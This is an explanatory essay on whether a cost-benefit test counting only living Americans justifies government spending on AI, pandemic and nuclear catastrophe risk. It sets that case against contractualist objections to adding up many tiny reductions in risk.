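# The present-generation cost-benefit case for reducing AI risk, and the objection to adding up small risks

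## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

The present-generation case for reducing AI risk is the argument that governments should spend far more on preventing AI disasters, nuclear wars and pandemics, because the spending would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even if only people alive today counted. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make this case for the United States, where government agencies already run such tests on transport and environmental rules. The main opposition comes from contractualism, a view in moral philosophy whose defenders doubt that a government can justify a policy by adding up very small benefits to very many people when another policy would greatly benefit a few.

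Suppose a programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, which Shulman and Thornley define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Each of 330 million Americans then has a slightly better chance of surviving the next decade. In their calculation, the improvement is at least 0.055 percentage points each, or about 1 chance in 1,800. Nobody can identify a person whom the programme will save, but multiplying 0.055 percent by 330 million gives 181,500 lives saved in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes. The first question is whether a government may treat 330 million slight improvements as equivalent to 181,500 rescues. The second is whether the argument for the programme needs that multiplication. If each taxpayer gets a reduction in risk that is worth more to her than her share of the bill, a government might be able to justify the programme to each taxpayer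 separately, without adding up the benefits to different people.

### The value of a statistical life

People often trade money against small risks. They buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and they want higher pay for servicing nuclear reactors. Economists use such choices, or surveys, to estimate people's willingness to pay, which here means the most a person would pay to lower their chance of dying.

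The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together avert one expected death. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, the group faces one expected death. If each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk, the group's VSL is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the same calculation for one person, whose VSL is $10 million if she would pay $1,000 to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000.

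The expected number of deaths is an average, so the actual number may differ. If the 10,000 risks are independent, there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody in the group would have died even without the risk reduction, and about a 26 percent chance that two or more would have. The $10 million is also not a price on anyone's life. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says that it puts no dollar value on individual lives and relies on what people would pay for small reductions in risk. The Department of Transportation assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk removed, so the woman who would pay $1,000 to remove 1 chance in 10,000 would pay $2,000 to remove 2. It warns that this assumption fails once the payment takes a large part of her income. She could not pay $10 million to escape certain death, because she does not have it. The figure is the sum of what many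 people would each pay to remove a small risk. The EPA's Science Advisory Board (SAB) similarly describes a statistical life as small risk reductions that analysts add up across many individuals until the total reaches one life. In its example, reducing the average risk of 310 million Americans by 1 in a million saves 310 statistical lives.

Cost-benefit analysis is a test that puts a policy's gains and losses in money, adds them over everyone counted, and approves the policy if the gains exceed the losses. Where a policy saves lives, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains, the agency works out the number of statistical lives and multiplies it by the VSL. Say that better guard rails would cut the annual risk of each of a million drivers by 1 in 100,000. That makes ten expected deaths averted, worth $100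 million at the VSL above. The rails pass the test if they cost $60 million a year and fail if they cost $150 million. (Analysts also discount costs and benefits that arrive in later years, at a fixed annual rate.)

If 100,000 people, rather than a million drivers, each got a reduction ten times as large, 1 in 10,000, the policy would still prevent ten expected deaths, and the benefit would still be valued at $100 million. This method gives the same value to a small reduction for many people and a larger reduction for fewer people whenever the expected number of deaths prevented is the same.

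### Claims, and the man in the transmitter room

Philosophers who object to this sort of adding often start from an example in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm, his hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would require switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match to a very large audience, with an hour left to play, and Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits. Should the station rescue him now or after the match?

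Scanlon's answer is that we should act now, however many people are watching. Contractualists generally agree with him, but not every reader does. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the passage during that year's tournament. He allowed that some members of Scanlon's own philosophy department at Harvard might act at once, but he thought the example fails as an appeal to what people commonly believe. He may have been joking, but the argument depends on readers sharing Scanlon's reaction.

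Applying a cost-benefit test to the case shows what bothers Scanlon. If five million viewers would each pay $2 to keep the picture, together they would pay $10 million to leave Jones where he is. That is as much as the 10,000 people above would pay to avert an expected death, and Jones faces something less bad than death. If $10 million does not outweigh an hour of electric shocks, the total from a large enough audience will.

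A claim, also called a complaint, is a person's moral reason to have one option chosen. The more she stands to gain or lose, the stronger her claim. Jones has a strong claim to having the transmitter off, and each viewer has a weak claim to having it on. These claims compete because nobody can satisfy both. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, adds that a claim is stronger the worse off its holder would be without help, which further strengthens Jones's claim. Aggregation means combining different people's claims into a total that can outweigh another person's claim. Utilitarians, who hold that people ought to bring about the greatest total well-being, aggregate without limit. Anyone who decides solely by a cost-benefit test does the same, but adds up dollars instead of well-being.

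Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it cannot be justified to each affected person individually. In his own formula, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that only the reasons of single individuals count in deciding whether someone could reasonably reject a principle. Five million viewers therefore cannot pool their small objections into one large one. Being reasonable also involves considering everyone else's position. A reasonable viewer will drop her objection to losing fifteen minutes of football once she sees that the only alternative is for Jones to go on getting shocks.

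The ban on pooling rests on an idea that John Rawls called the separateness of persons. Someone who accepts a painful injection today to avoid an illness next month chooses sensibly, because the same person gets the pain and the benefit. If the station frees Jones, no one bears the combined loss of the five million viewers, and the worst that happens to anybody is missing fifteen minutes of football.

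A contractualist can accept all this and still concede that waiting would produce more good overall. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, which applies the view to charitable giving (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation), concedes this about the transmitter room but holds that one ought to help Jones anyway. So two people can agree about which outcome is better and still disagree about what the station may do. Similarly, a critic of aggregation in government decisions about catastrophes need not dispute the figure of 181,500 lives.

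### Which claims may be added

The simplest way to apply the view is pairwise comparison, which means comparing people's claims one against one and siding with the person whose claim is strongest. Jones's claim is stronger than that of each of the five million viewers taken individually, so pairwise comparison favors him.

Numbers can still matter when claims are equal. If a rescuer can save either one person or two others from death, but not all three, Scanlon argues that she ought to save the two. If she saved the one or tossed a coin, she would be acting as though only one person were on each side, and the second of the two could fairly object that his presence had made no difference to her.

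Strict pairwise comparison is harder to defend when the competing claims are unequal but close. Voorhoeve imagines a health service that can either save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or prevent some number of young adults from becoming paraplegic. Because death is worse than paraplegia, strict pairwise comparison favours saving the one, whether the alternative would spare ten people or a million. Many people who would free Jones without hesitation find that very hard to accept.

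Partial aggregation is an attempt to keep both reactions. On this view, we may sum claims against a stronger claim only if each of them is strong enough to be relevant to it. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, named one version "Aggregate Relevant Claims". In this version, the decision-maker sets aside every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing one, then satisfies the greatest sum of the remaining claims, with stronger claims counting for more.

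In Voorhoeve's later paper, a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one if a person may spare himself the smaller harm rather than save a stranger from the larger. A man who can pay either to prevent his own paraplegia or to cure a stranger's terminal illness may look after himself, though it would be admirable to put the stranger first. He may not let the stranger die to spare himself a headache. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death and headaches are not, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

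There is some evidence that this pattern of judgement appeals to people who have no theory to defend. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9 percent thought that some number of paraplegias could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 31.2 percent would save the life in both cases, and only 4.9 percent thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death. The respondents were mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve doubts that they represent even philosophers in general.

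A partial aggregationist therefore won't dismiss a catastrophe programme merely because it helps many people a little. She will ask who loses if the government pays for it, and how much they lose. She then has to decide whether, compared with that loss, cutting a person's chance of dying by 0.055 percentage points is more like the paraplegia or more like the headache.

### A lottery of harm

A small chance of death is hard to place on that scale because philosophers disagree about how strong a claim it gives a person. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses an example from Michael Otsuka that illustrates the disagreement. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government has two ways to prevent the disaster. With the first, a Florida man, Bob Johnson, will certainly lose a leg. The second puts forty million Californians under a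 gigantic roulette wheel in the sky, which will release a ball that kills exactly one of them at random.

Judging the choice ex ante means judging each person's claim by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Each Californian faces a 1-in-40-million chance of death, about the same risk people take when they cross the road or cook with gas. Bob faces the certain loss of a leg. Compared one at a time, his claim is stronger than any Californian's, which favors the wheel.

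To judge it ex post is to judge claims by the harms people suffer in each possible outcome, discounted by that outcome's improbability. Wherever the ball lands, somebody dies. Nobody can yet say who, but that person has a claim against death itself, and since a death is certain there is nothing to discount. A claim against death outweighs a claim against losing a leg, so the government should spare California and let Bob lose his leg. (Ex post does not mean with hindsight here. The government makes both judgements before the wheel spins.)

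The discount applies when the harm is uncertain. In a variant, a gun in the sky points at each Californian, and each gun independently has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing. Each person's ex ante prospects are the same as under the wheel, but there is now a 37 percent chance that no gun fires, which reduces the claim of whoever would be worst off by 37 percent. There is also a 26 percent chance of at least two deaths, so the second-worst-off person has a claim too, though a much weaker one.

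Otsuka's intuition is that the government should let Bob lose his leg rather than spin the wheel. Steuwer thinks spinning it is permissible, since before the spin the government is not imposing certain death on any particular Californian. Either way, the wheel case can be judged without adding up claims across people. Ex ante, Bob's certain loss of a leg is compared with one person's tiny chance of death, and ex post it is compared with one certain death. A catastrophe is a different kind of lottery from both the wheel and the guns, since either billions die together or, far more probably, nobody does. There is dispute over how much an ex post claim is worth under a correlated risk like that, which strikes many people together or nobody.

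### Leaving out future generations

Many of the people who want more spending to prevent catastrophes are longtermists, who are especially concerned with how humanity's long-term future goes. One prominent longtermist argument is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living happy lives. Many people do not think it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and a contractualist may wonder who could be owed a justification for their not existing. Shulman and Thornley also worry that a government that took this argument seriously would impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk.

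The calculation counts only the 330 million Americans already alive, each of whom has a life to lose, so the objection about people who may never exist does not apply.

The objection to aggregation still applies when only living people are counted, because it does not depend on when the beneficiaries live. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, raises it against longtermist spending. She grants, for the sake of argument, that future people have claims to assistance just as the living do, but she disputes the strength of those claims because any one person's risk would fall so little. A critic can raise the same doubt about a living American, whose risk would fall by 0.055 percentage points. That reduction may give her a stronger claim than a person in the far future could have, and how much stronger will matter to a partial aggregationist. But the figure of 181,500 lives still comes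 from multiplying a small chance by 330 million people.

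## The case that counts only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley start with a list of programmes and their total cost. They estimate how much the programmes would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, then convert that reduction into lives, which gives the figure of 181,500, and then into dollars. They choose low values for most of the benefits and a high value for the cost, so a sceptic who accepts the method has less to dispute.

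Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), had already used the value people place on their own lives to argue that avoiding such disasters is worth a great deal of money. Shulman and Thornley add a priced list and a calculation that works even if nobody born after 2025 counts.

### What the money would buy

Most of the list concerns pandemics. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the viral families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would test waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The nuclear items are mainly diplomatic and procedural, such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. On AI, the government would fund research into how to make very powerful systems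 do what their developers intend, what goes on inside neural networks, and what norms and institutions might govern AI development.

Most of the cost is for pandemic defence. The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years, which Shulman and Thornley double to cover ten years. The observatory would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, or $122.4 billion over the decade. A bigger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention adds $80 million a year. They allow up to $10 billion each for the nuclear measures and for AI safety and governance. The total is $319.6 billion, and they use $400 billion as a ceiling.

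AI therefore accounts for about 3 percent of the cost, although it poses more risk than pandemics and nuclear war combined according to the speculative estimates they take from the philosopher Toby Ord. They estimate how much risk the whole package would remove but give no separate figure for AI, so their calculation doesn't show whether the $10 billion for AI would pass a cost-benefit test by itself.

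### From a lower risk to a sum of money

The argument depends on Shulman and Thornley's judgement that the package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They concede that they don't have space for a full defence, and offer a thought experiment instead. It involves an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ in whatever we are uncertain about. If some feature has a 55 percent probability given our evidence, 55 percent of the worlds have it. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe within ten years in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this a low bar.

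The rest is arithmetic.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a global catastrophe | judgement | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 × 5/9 | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the reduction came this year | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
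| Part that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |
| Cost of the package | itemised total, rounded up | under $400 billion |

The fraction 5/9 is the minimum death toll of 5 billion divided by 9 billion, which they expect the world population to stay below until 2035. They assume that everyone is equally likely to be among the dead. The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, when its central figure was $11.8 million.

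Discounting cuts the benefit almost in half. Agencies discount partly because money could earn a return in the meantime and partly because people prefer good things sooner. Shulman and Thornley apply 7 percent a year, the highest rate the White House asked agencies to use. They also assume that the government pays the full cost on the first day and that the entire reduction in risk comes at the end of the decade.

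The last adjustment limits the benefits to Americans alive in 2025. Some of them will die of other causes before 2035, and some people who will be alive then have not yet been born. About 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025, according to an estimate based on population projections and life tables. That leaves $517 billion, about 1.3 times the $400 billion ceiling. This figure excludes benefits to the rest of the world.

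### A less cautious version

Shulman and Thornley think the true benefit is much larger. Their best estimate of the risk reduction is 0.5 percentage points, and using that figure alone raises the benefit to more than 5 times the cost. If they also use the central VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is about $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

Most of that jump comes from the larger judged effect on risk, which multiplies the benefit by 5. The higher VSL and the lower discount rate together multiply it by about 2.5. The $8.05 trillion also includes benefits to people who will be born by 2035. If only four-fifths of it goes to Americans alive today, the ratio is about 16.

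Even this version leaves out several benefits. The package would also prevent disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. Other countries would benefit too, and some might share the cost. An intervention that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by only 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but a coalition could find it worthwhile. The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same reasoning applies to starving in a nuclear winter.

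A separate argument for the pandemic items doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion in total, according to one estimate. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly risk is roughly 1 percent, and lowering it by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic items on the list cost about $30 billion a year, so they would roughly pay for themselves by reducing the risk of another Covid. This argument doesn't extend to the AI items because there is no comparable record of AI disasters from which to estimate a frequency.

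### Counting years instead of lives

A critic might suspect that the result depends on using VSL. Health economists often count quality-adjusted years of life instead and ask how much a health system should pay for each. American researchers have long cited a threshold of $50,000 per quality-adjusted year. Shulman and Thornley object that the number has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it since the mid-1990s. Adjusting it for inflation and growth since 1995 would raise it above $100,000.

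Shulman and Thornley estimate that preventing a global catastrophe in 2033 that would have killed all Americans would save them about 14.6 billion years of life. Multiplying 5/9 of that by the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk and by $100,000 per year of life, then discounting at 7 percent a year for a decade, gives a benefit of about $412 billion, so the package narrowly passes. At $50,000 per year of life, the benefit is about $206 billion and the package as a whole fails, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual interventions would still pass.

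The pass at $100,000 is even narrower than it looks, because the $412 billion includes years of life for people not yet born. If Americans now alive account for roughly four-fifths of it, as in the main calculation, about $330 billion remains, which is more than the itemised cost of $319.6 billion but less than the ceiling of $400 billion.

The two methods give different results because 14.6 billion years is about 44 years for each of 330 million people, which at $100,000 a year comes to $4.4 million per person. Even the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's range is well above that. On the cautious assumption about risk, the margin depends a good deal on the value assigned to a life. If the package would remove 0.5 points of risk, it passes the cost-benefit test under either method.

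### Agency figures in 2026

Official VSL figures have risen since Shulman and Thornley chose theirs. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as effective from March 2026, sets VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes grow. Changing only the VSL, from the cautious $7 million to $14.2 million, would raise the $517 billion to about $1.05 trillion.

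In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis of regulations. The revision replaced discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with a single rate of 2 percent, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In January 2025 the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* told OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB did so the next month, so the rates for judging regulations are 3 and 7 percent again.

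Much of the package would be federal spending rather than regulation, and Circular A-94 covers such spending. As director of OMB, Vought (2025) revoked the circular's 2023 edition and reinstated the 1992 edition in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. OMB (2026) has issued new rates for this year, but they are for cost-effectiveness studies and lease-or-buy decisions, not for a cost-benefit test of a public programme.

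None of this weakens the cautious calculation, which already used a discount rate of 7 percent and put the benefit to living Americans at $517 billion. The benefit would be about $756 billion at 3 percent and about $834 billion at the abandoned rate of 2 percent.

It matters more that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the change came with a new rule on power-plant turbines. The EPA says its estimates of these benefits are too uncertain, according to ABC News (2026). It will keep quantifying the emissions but won't put a dollar value on their effects until it trusts its models enough. Lee Zeldin, who runs the agency, told critics it would still consider lives saved when it sets limits.

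So the EPA has stopped assigning a money value to lives saved by reducing these two pollutants, but it hasn't abolished VSL in general. The exception is still large, because the affected rules account for most of the mortality benefits of recent EPA regulations, as W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the federal method of pricing health risks, noted in comments published by Newsday. He called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented." Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rebuts each of the agency's reasons and points out that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty.

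In a smaller retreat in February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's and returned to one VSL for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

The EPA's decision is awkward for Shulman and Thornley because part of their case is that governments already work this way. If uncertainty about the effects of soot is a reason to put no price on the deaths it causes, an official could give the same reason for ignoring the risk of an AI disaster, which is far more uncertain. That would be a poor reason, because leaving a benefit out of the sum amounts to valuing it at zero, which is much less accurate than using an uncertain estimate.

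### Why leave out the long-term future?

Shulman and Thornley think longtermism is a bad basis for a democratic government's policy because voters would not accept the sacrifices it demands. They do not try to show that it is false.

Those sacrifices, they write, might include paying researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small risk. A government could also build self-sustaining underground colonies, permanently cut off from the rest of the world, and train the residents to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes, particularly on consumption, and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people of cures for their diseases. They argue that a government that tried this would lose most of its support, and that a policy no democratic government could keep in place does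 little for future generations either.

Advocates of funding whatever passes a cost-benefit test would be asking for much less. Executive orders have required agencies to run such tests on major regulations since Reagan's presidency, so the government would be extending a familiar procedure to a neglected subject. Shulman and Thornley claim that this policy would also reduce existential risk (the risk of a disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential) by almost as much as a longtermist policy would.

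Their reason is that the best measures come first, and each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance and an observatory would halve the second, so either measure alone removes half a percentage point. Once the observatory exists, though, safer research removes only a quarter of a point. If a government had already bought everything that passes the test, the more expensive measures would have less risk left to reduce.

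That arithmetic is sound, but the claim of "almost as much" is harder to verify. Shulman and Thornley support it with a chart of risk removed per dollar, but they call each intervention's position on the chart provisional and the scale unreliable. They concede that nuclear measures save many lives in the near term but do less to prevent extinction, so a strict longtermist would move some money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemics.

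Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis should include what people will pay for things that do not benefit themselves, and this is the only way they let the far future count. If each American would pay $5 a year for refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year on them. In Shulman and Thornley's view, longtermists may try to persuade people to pay more, but they should not press for spending beyond what their fellow citizens would support, even in private, and even once the government has funded everything that passes a cost-benefit test.

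Shulman and Thornley also disagree with Matheny here. They cite his paper as an example of the mistake of counting future people when calculating a programme's cost per life saved, then claiming that the programme beats the thresholds governments use for present people. If governments funded every programme that passed this test, most citizens would find the cost unacceptable.

### How much would be best?

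Shulman and Thornley ask whether a package with a given price is worth buying, while the economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with Covid-19, which threatened the United States with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In response, people cut back their economic activity, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large as that mortality rate. Jones admits that the analogy is loose and that nobody showed 4 percent to be the right amount. An earlier model that he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent and implied that Americans would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

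His model has one representative person who cares only about her own life. She has an income y and divides it between consumption c, which she enjoys now, and spending x on reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period, which Jones takes to be ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ. The more she has spent, the lower δ is. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth V to her, and a factor β discounts it because it lies in the future. She chooses x to make this as large as possible:

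u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consuming c. At the best choice of x, moving one more dollar either way would not help her:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side of this first-order condition is what she loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is what she gains by spending that dollar on safety, which is the resulting fall in the probability of death multiplied by the value of the life at stake. If the right side is larger, she should spend more on safety.

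Jones rearranges this into a formula for s, the share of income that she should spend:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum. The risk is the probability of extinction, which he sets at 1 percent. The value of life is the worth of her remaining years divided by a year's consumption. With a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a person, it is about 180. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8 percent, so she should spend a little under that share of her income.

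That answer is rough because all three factors change as she spends. The full calculation depends on how spending affects risk. In his baseline, Jones assumes that half of the 1 percent risk cannot be removed, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, with diminishing returns after that. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

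Jones varied the assumptions one at a time. The best share of GDP to spend was 8.3 percent with half the initial risk, 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk was removable, and 10.2 percent a year if the danger was twenty years off instead of ten. Counting the welfare of a future generation the size of the present one raised the share to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The average best share was 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school.

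The same concern for living people can also favour taking risks with AI. In slides from August 2025, Jones returns to an earlier thought experiment in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. People who are wary of gambles and gain little from extra consumption would accept a chance of about 2 percent at most. If AI also cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, even they would accept about 25 percent, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as dying because of AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025) study this trade-off between AI's benefits and dangers in a larger framework in *The Economics of p(doom)*. If only people alive today count, paying for safety research is easier to justify than slowing AI down, because some of them would die waiting for the cures.

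### Why a price for small risks does not scale up

The Department of Transportation's warning about payments that take a large part of someone's income applies here. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). A person can pay to remove a much smaller risk by giving up things she will hardly miss. As the payment grows, she has to give up things she needs more, so the most she would pay rises more slowly than the risk.

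Jones builds the effect into u(c). With the parameter value he chooses, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to her. If he ignores both this effect and the diminishing returns from safety spending, the baseline answer is 40 percent of GDP a year, which he notes is too large for those simplifications to hold. Accounting for diminishing returns lowers it to about 21 percent, and then accounting for the rising value of each dollar lowers it to 15.8 percent.

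Shulman and Thornley multiply by a fixed VSL without any such correction. This does little harm in their cautious version, where they value a reduction of about 1 in 1,800 spread over ten years, which is not very far from the risks for which researchers measure willingness to pay. The missing correction matters more in the less cautious version, where they value a reduction of about 1 in 360 at $11.8 million a life, or nearly $33,000 a person before discounting. The package costs far less than that, so it could still easily pass a cost-benefit test, but the ratio of 20 to 1 includes money that many people do not have.

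### What a dollar of safety spending buys

Jones's own inputs show a problem with his large percentages. In his baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that 0.25-point reduction is worth $25,000 a person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject that spending, and because returns diminish, spending a second year's GDP would reduce the risk by even less. Yet 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP.

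The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls. But when he weighs the cost of that spending against the value of life, he treats the whole ten-year period as one unit of consumption, while valuing life at 180 years of consumption. This makes the spending look about a tenth as expensive as it is. In consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and it would also be zero in more than a third of the simulations.

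The rough formula works better if 1.8 percent is read as a total for the whole period rather than a yearly share. It then gives about $1,000 a person, or $330 billion for the country, which happens to be close to the price of Shulman and Thornley's package. But that result assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones finds plausible but does not derive.

Jones is still right on the broader point that the lives of people now alive are valuable enough to justify very large sums, provided that the money reduces the risk enough. He and Shulman and Thornley disagree most about how much it would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package is about 1.3 percent of a year's GDP. Under the assumptions of Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect it to lower the combined risk from AI, pandemics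 and nuclear war by at least 0.1 points, over twenty times as much. If they are right, the package passes a cost-benefit test even on their cautious figures, but it fails if the money is only as effective as Jones's baseline assumes. Neither estimate comes from data.

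## The critics' case against summing small risk reductions

A critic of aggregation can accept every figure in Shulman and Thornley's calculation and still object to adding 330 million slight improvements in people's prospects into one enormous reason to spend the money. Curran develops this objection in detail from an example about AI.

### Ten patients and a hundred million citizens

A philanthropist named Arthur can afford one of two things. He can pay to treat ten patients who have tried everything else, and who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly live with it. Or he can fund AI security research. The 100 million people of some country face a one-in-a-million chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes, and Arthur's donation would halve that chance.

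The research lowers each citizen's risk by 1 in 2 million. Across 100 million citizens, it would save 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment. At a VSL of $10 million, a cost-benefit analyst would value the research at $500 million and the treatment at $100 million, and tell Arthur to fund the research.

Curran thinks that anyone who is sceptical about aggregation must tell Arthur to treat the patients rather than fund the research. She grants that the research does more good in expectation, but she asks what Arthur owes to the people affected. A sceptic may judge their claims ex ante or ex post, and may either refuse to add claims at all or agree to add only the relevant ones, so there are four possible views. Curran argues that Arthur should treat the patients on all four.

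### Judging each person's prospects

Ex ante, the treatment raises a patient's chance of survival by almost 100 percentage points, while the research raises a citizen's by 0.00005 points. Someone who compares claims one pair at a time will therefore side with the patient, however many citizens there are. She would do so even if there were only one patient instead of ten.

Partial aggregation looks more promising for the research. If the citizens' claims were relevant to the patients', Arthur could add up all 100 million of them, and their total would be larger than the patients'. Curran gives two arguments that the citizens' claims are not relevant.

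One argument relies on the original reasons for distrusting aggregation. Nobody will experience the sum of 100 million tiny changes in prospects, just as nobody experiences the combined annoyance of a football audience. Weighing such changes against a patient's life also seems disrespectful to her, because it fails to take seriously how much she stands to lose.

For the other argument, Curran turns Voorhoeve's account of relevance into what she calls the sacrifice test. A claim to be spared a smaller harm is relevant to a claim to be spared a larger one only if a person would be permitted to refuse the smaller harm even when accepting it would save someone else from the larger one.

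She then applies the test to risk, with a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. Nobody else is around, and the child will probably die if he does nothing. The road is fairly dangerous and he can't see far along it, so if he crosses, there is a very small risk that a vehicle will appear and kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. If he may not put his own tiny risk of death ahead of the child's large one, then tiny risks fail the test, and Arthur must treat the citizens' claims as he would headaches.

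Some people have told Curran that their intuitions change when the rescuer has to enter a low-risk death lottery instead of crossing a road. She is unsure whether she shares their reaction, and in any case she trusts judgements about everyday situations more than those about very abstract ones.

That seems reasonable, but moving from Harry to Arthur raises a larger problem. Harry decides alone, and he will almost certainly survive. If 100 million people each had to run an independent 1-in-2-million risk to save ten children, about 50 of them would die. Each may still be obliged to accept the risk when he considers only himself and the children, but it is much less obvious that a government should send them all across the road. Headaches don't raise this problem, because nobody dies however many people accept one. A defender of the ex ante view can reply that only each person's prospects matter,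 but that is the point in dispute.

### Risks that strike everyone or nobody

Judging claims ex post might seem to favor funding the research, because a death counts in full even when nobody can say who will die. If the AI threat worked like a disease that strikes people independently, roughly 100 citizens would die without the research and roughly 50 with it. Arthur could be practically certain of saving about 50 people, though he could not name them. Each would have as strong a claim as any patient. A critic who refuses to add unequal claims can still favor saving the greater number when the claims are equal, so she could tell Arthur to fund the research.

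An AI catastrophe differs from that disease. In Curran's example, either 100 million citizens die or none do, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 or 100 die.

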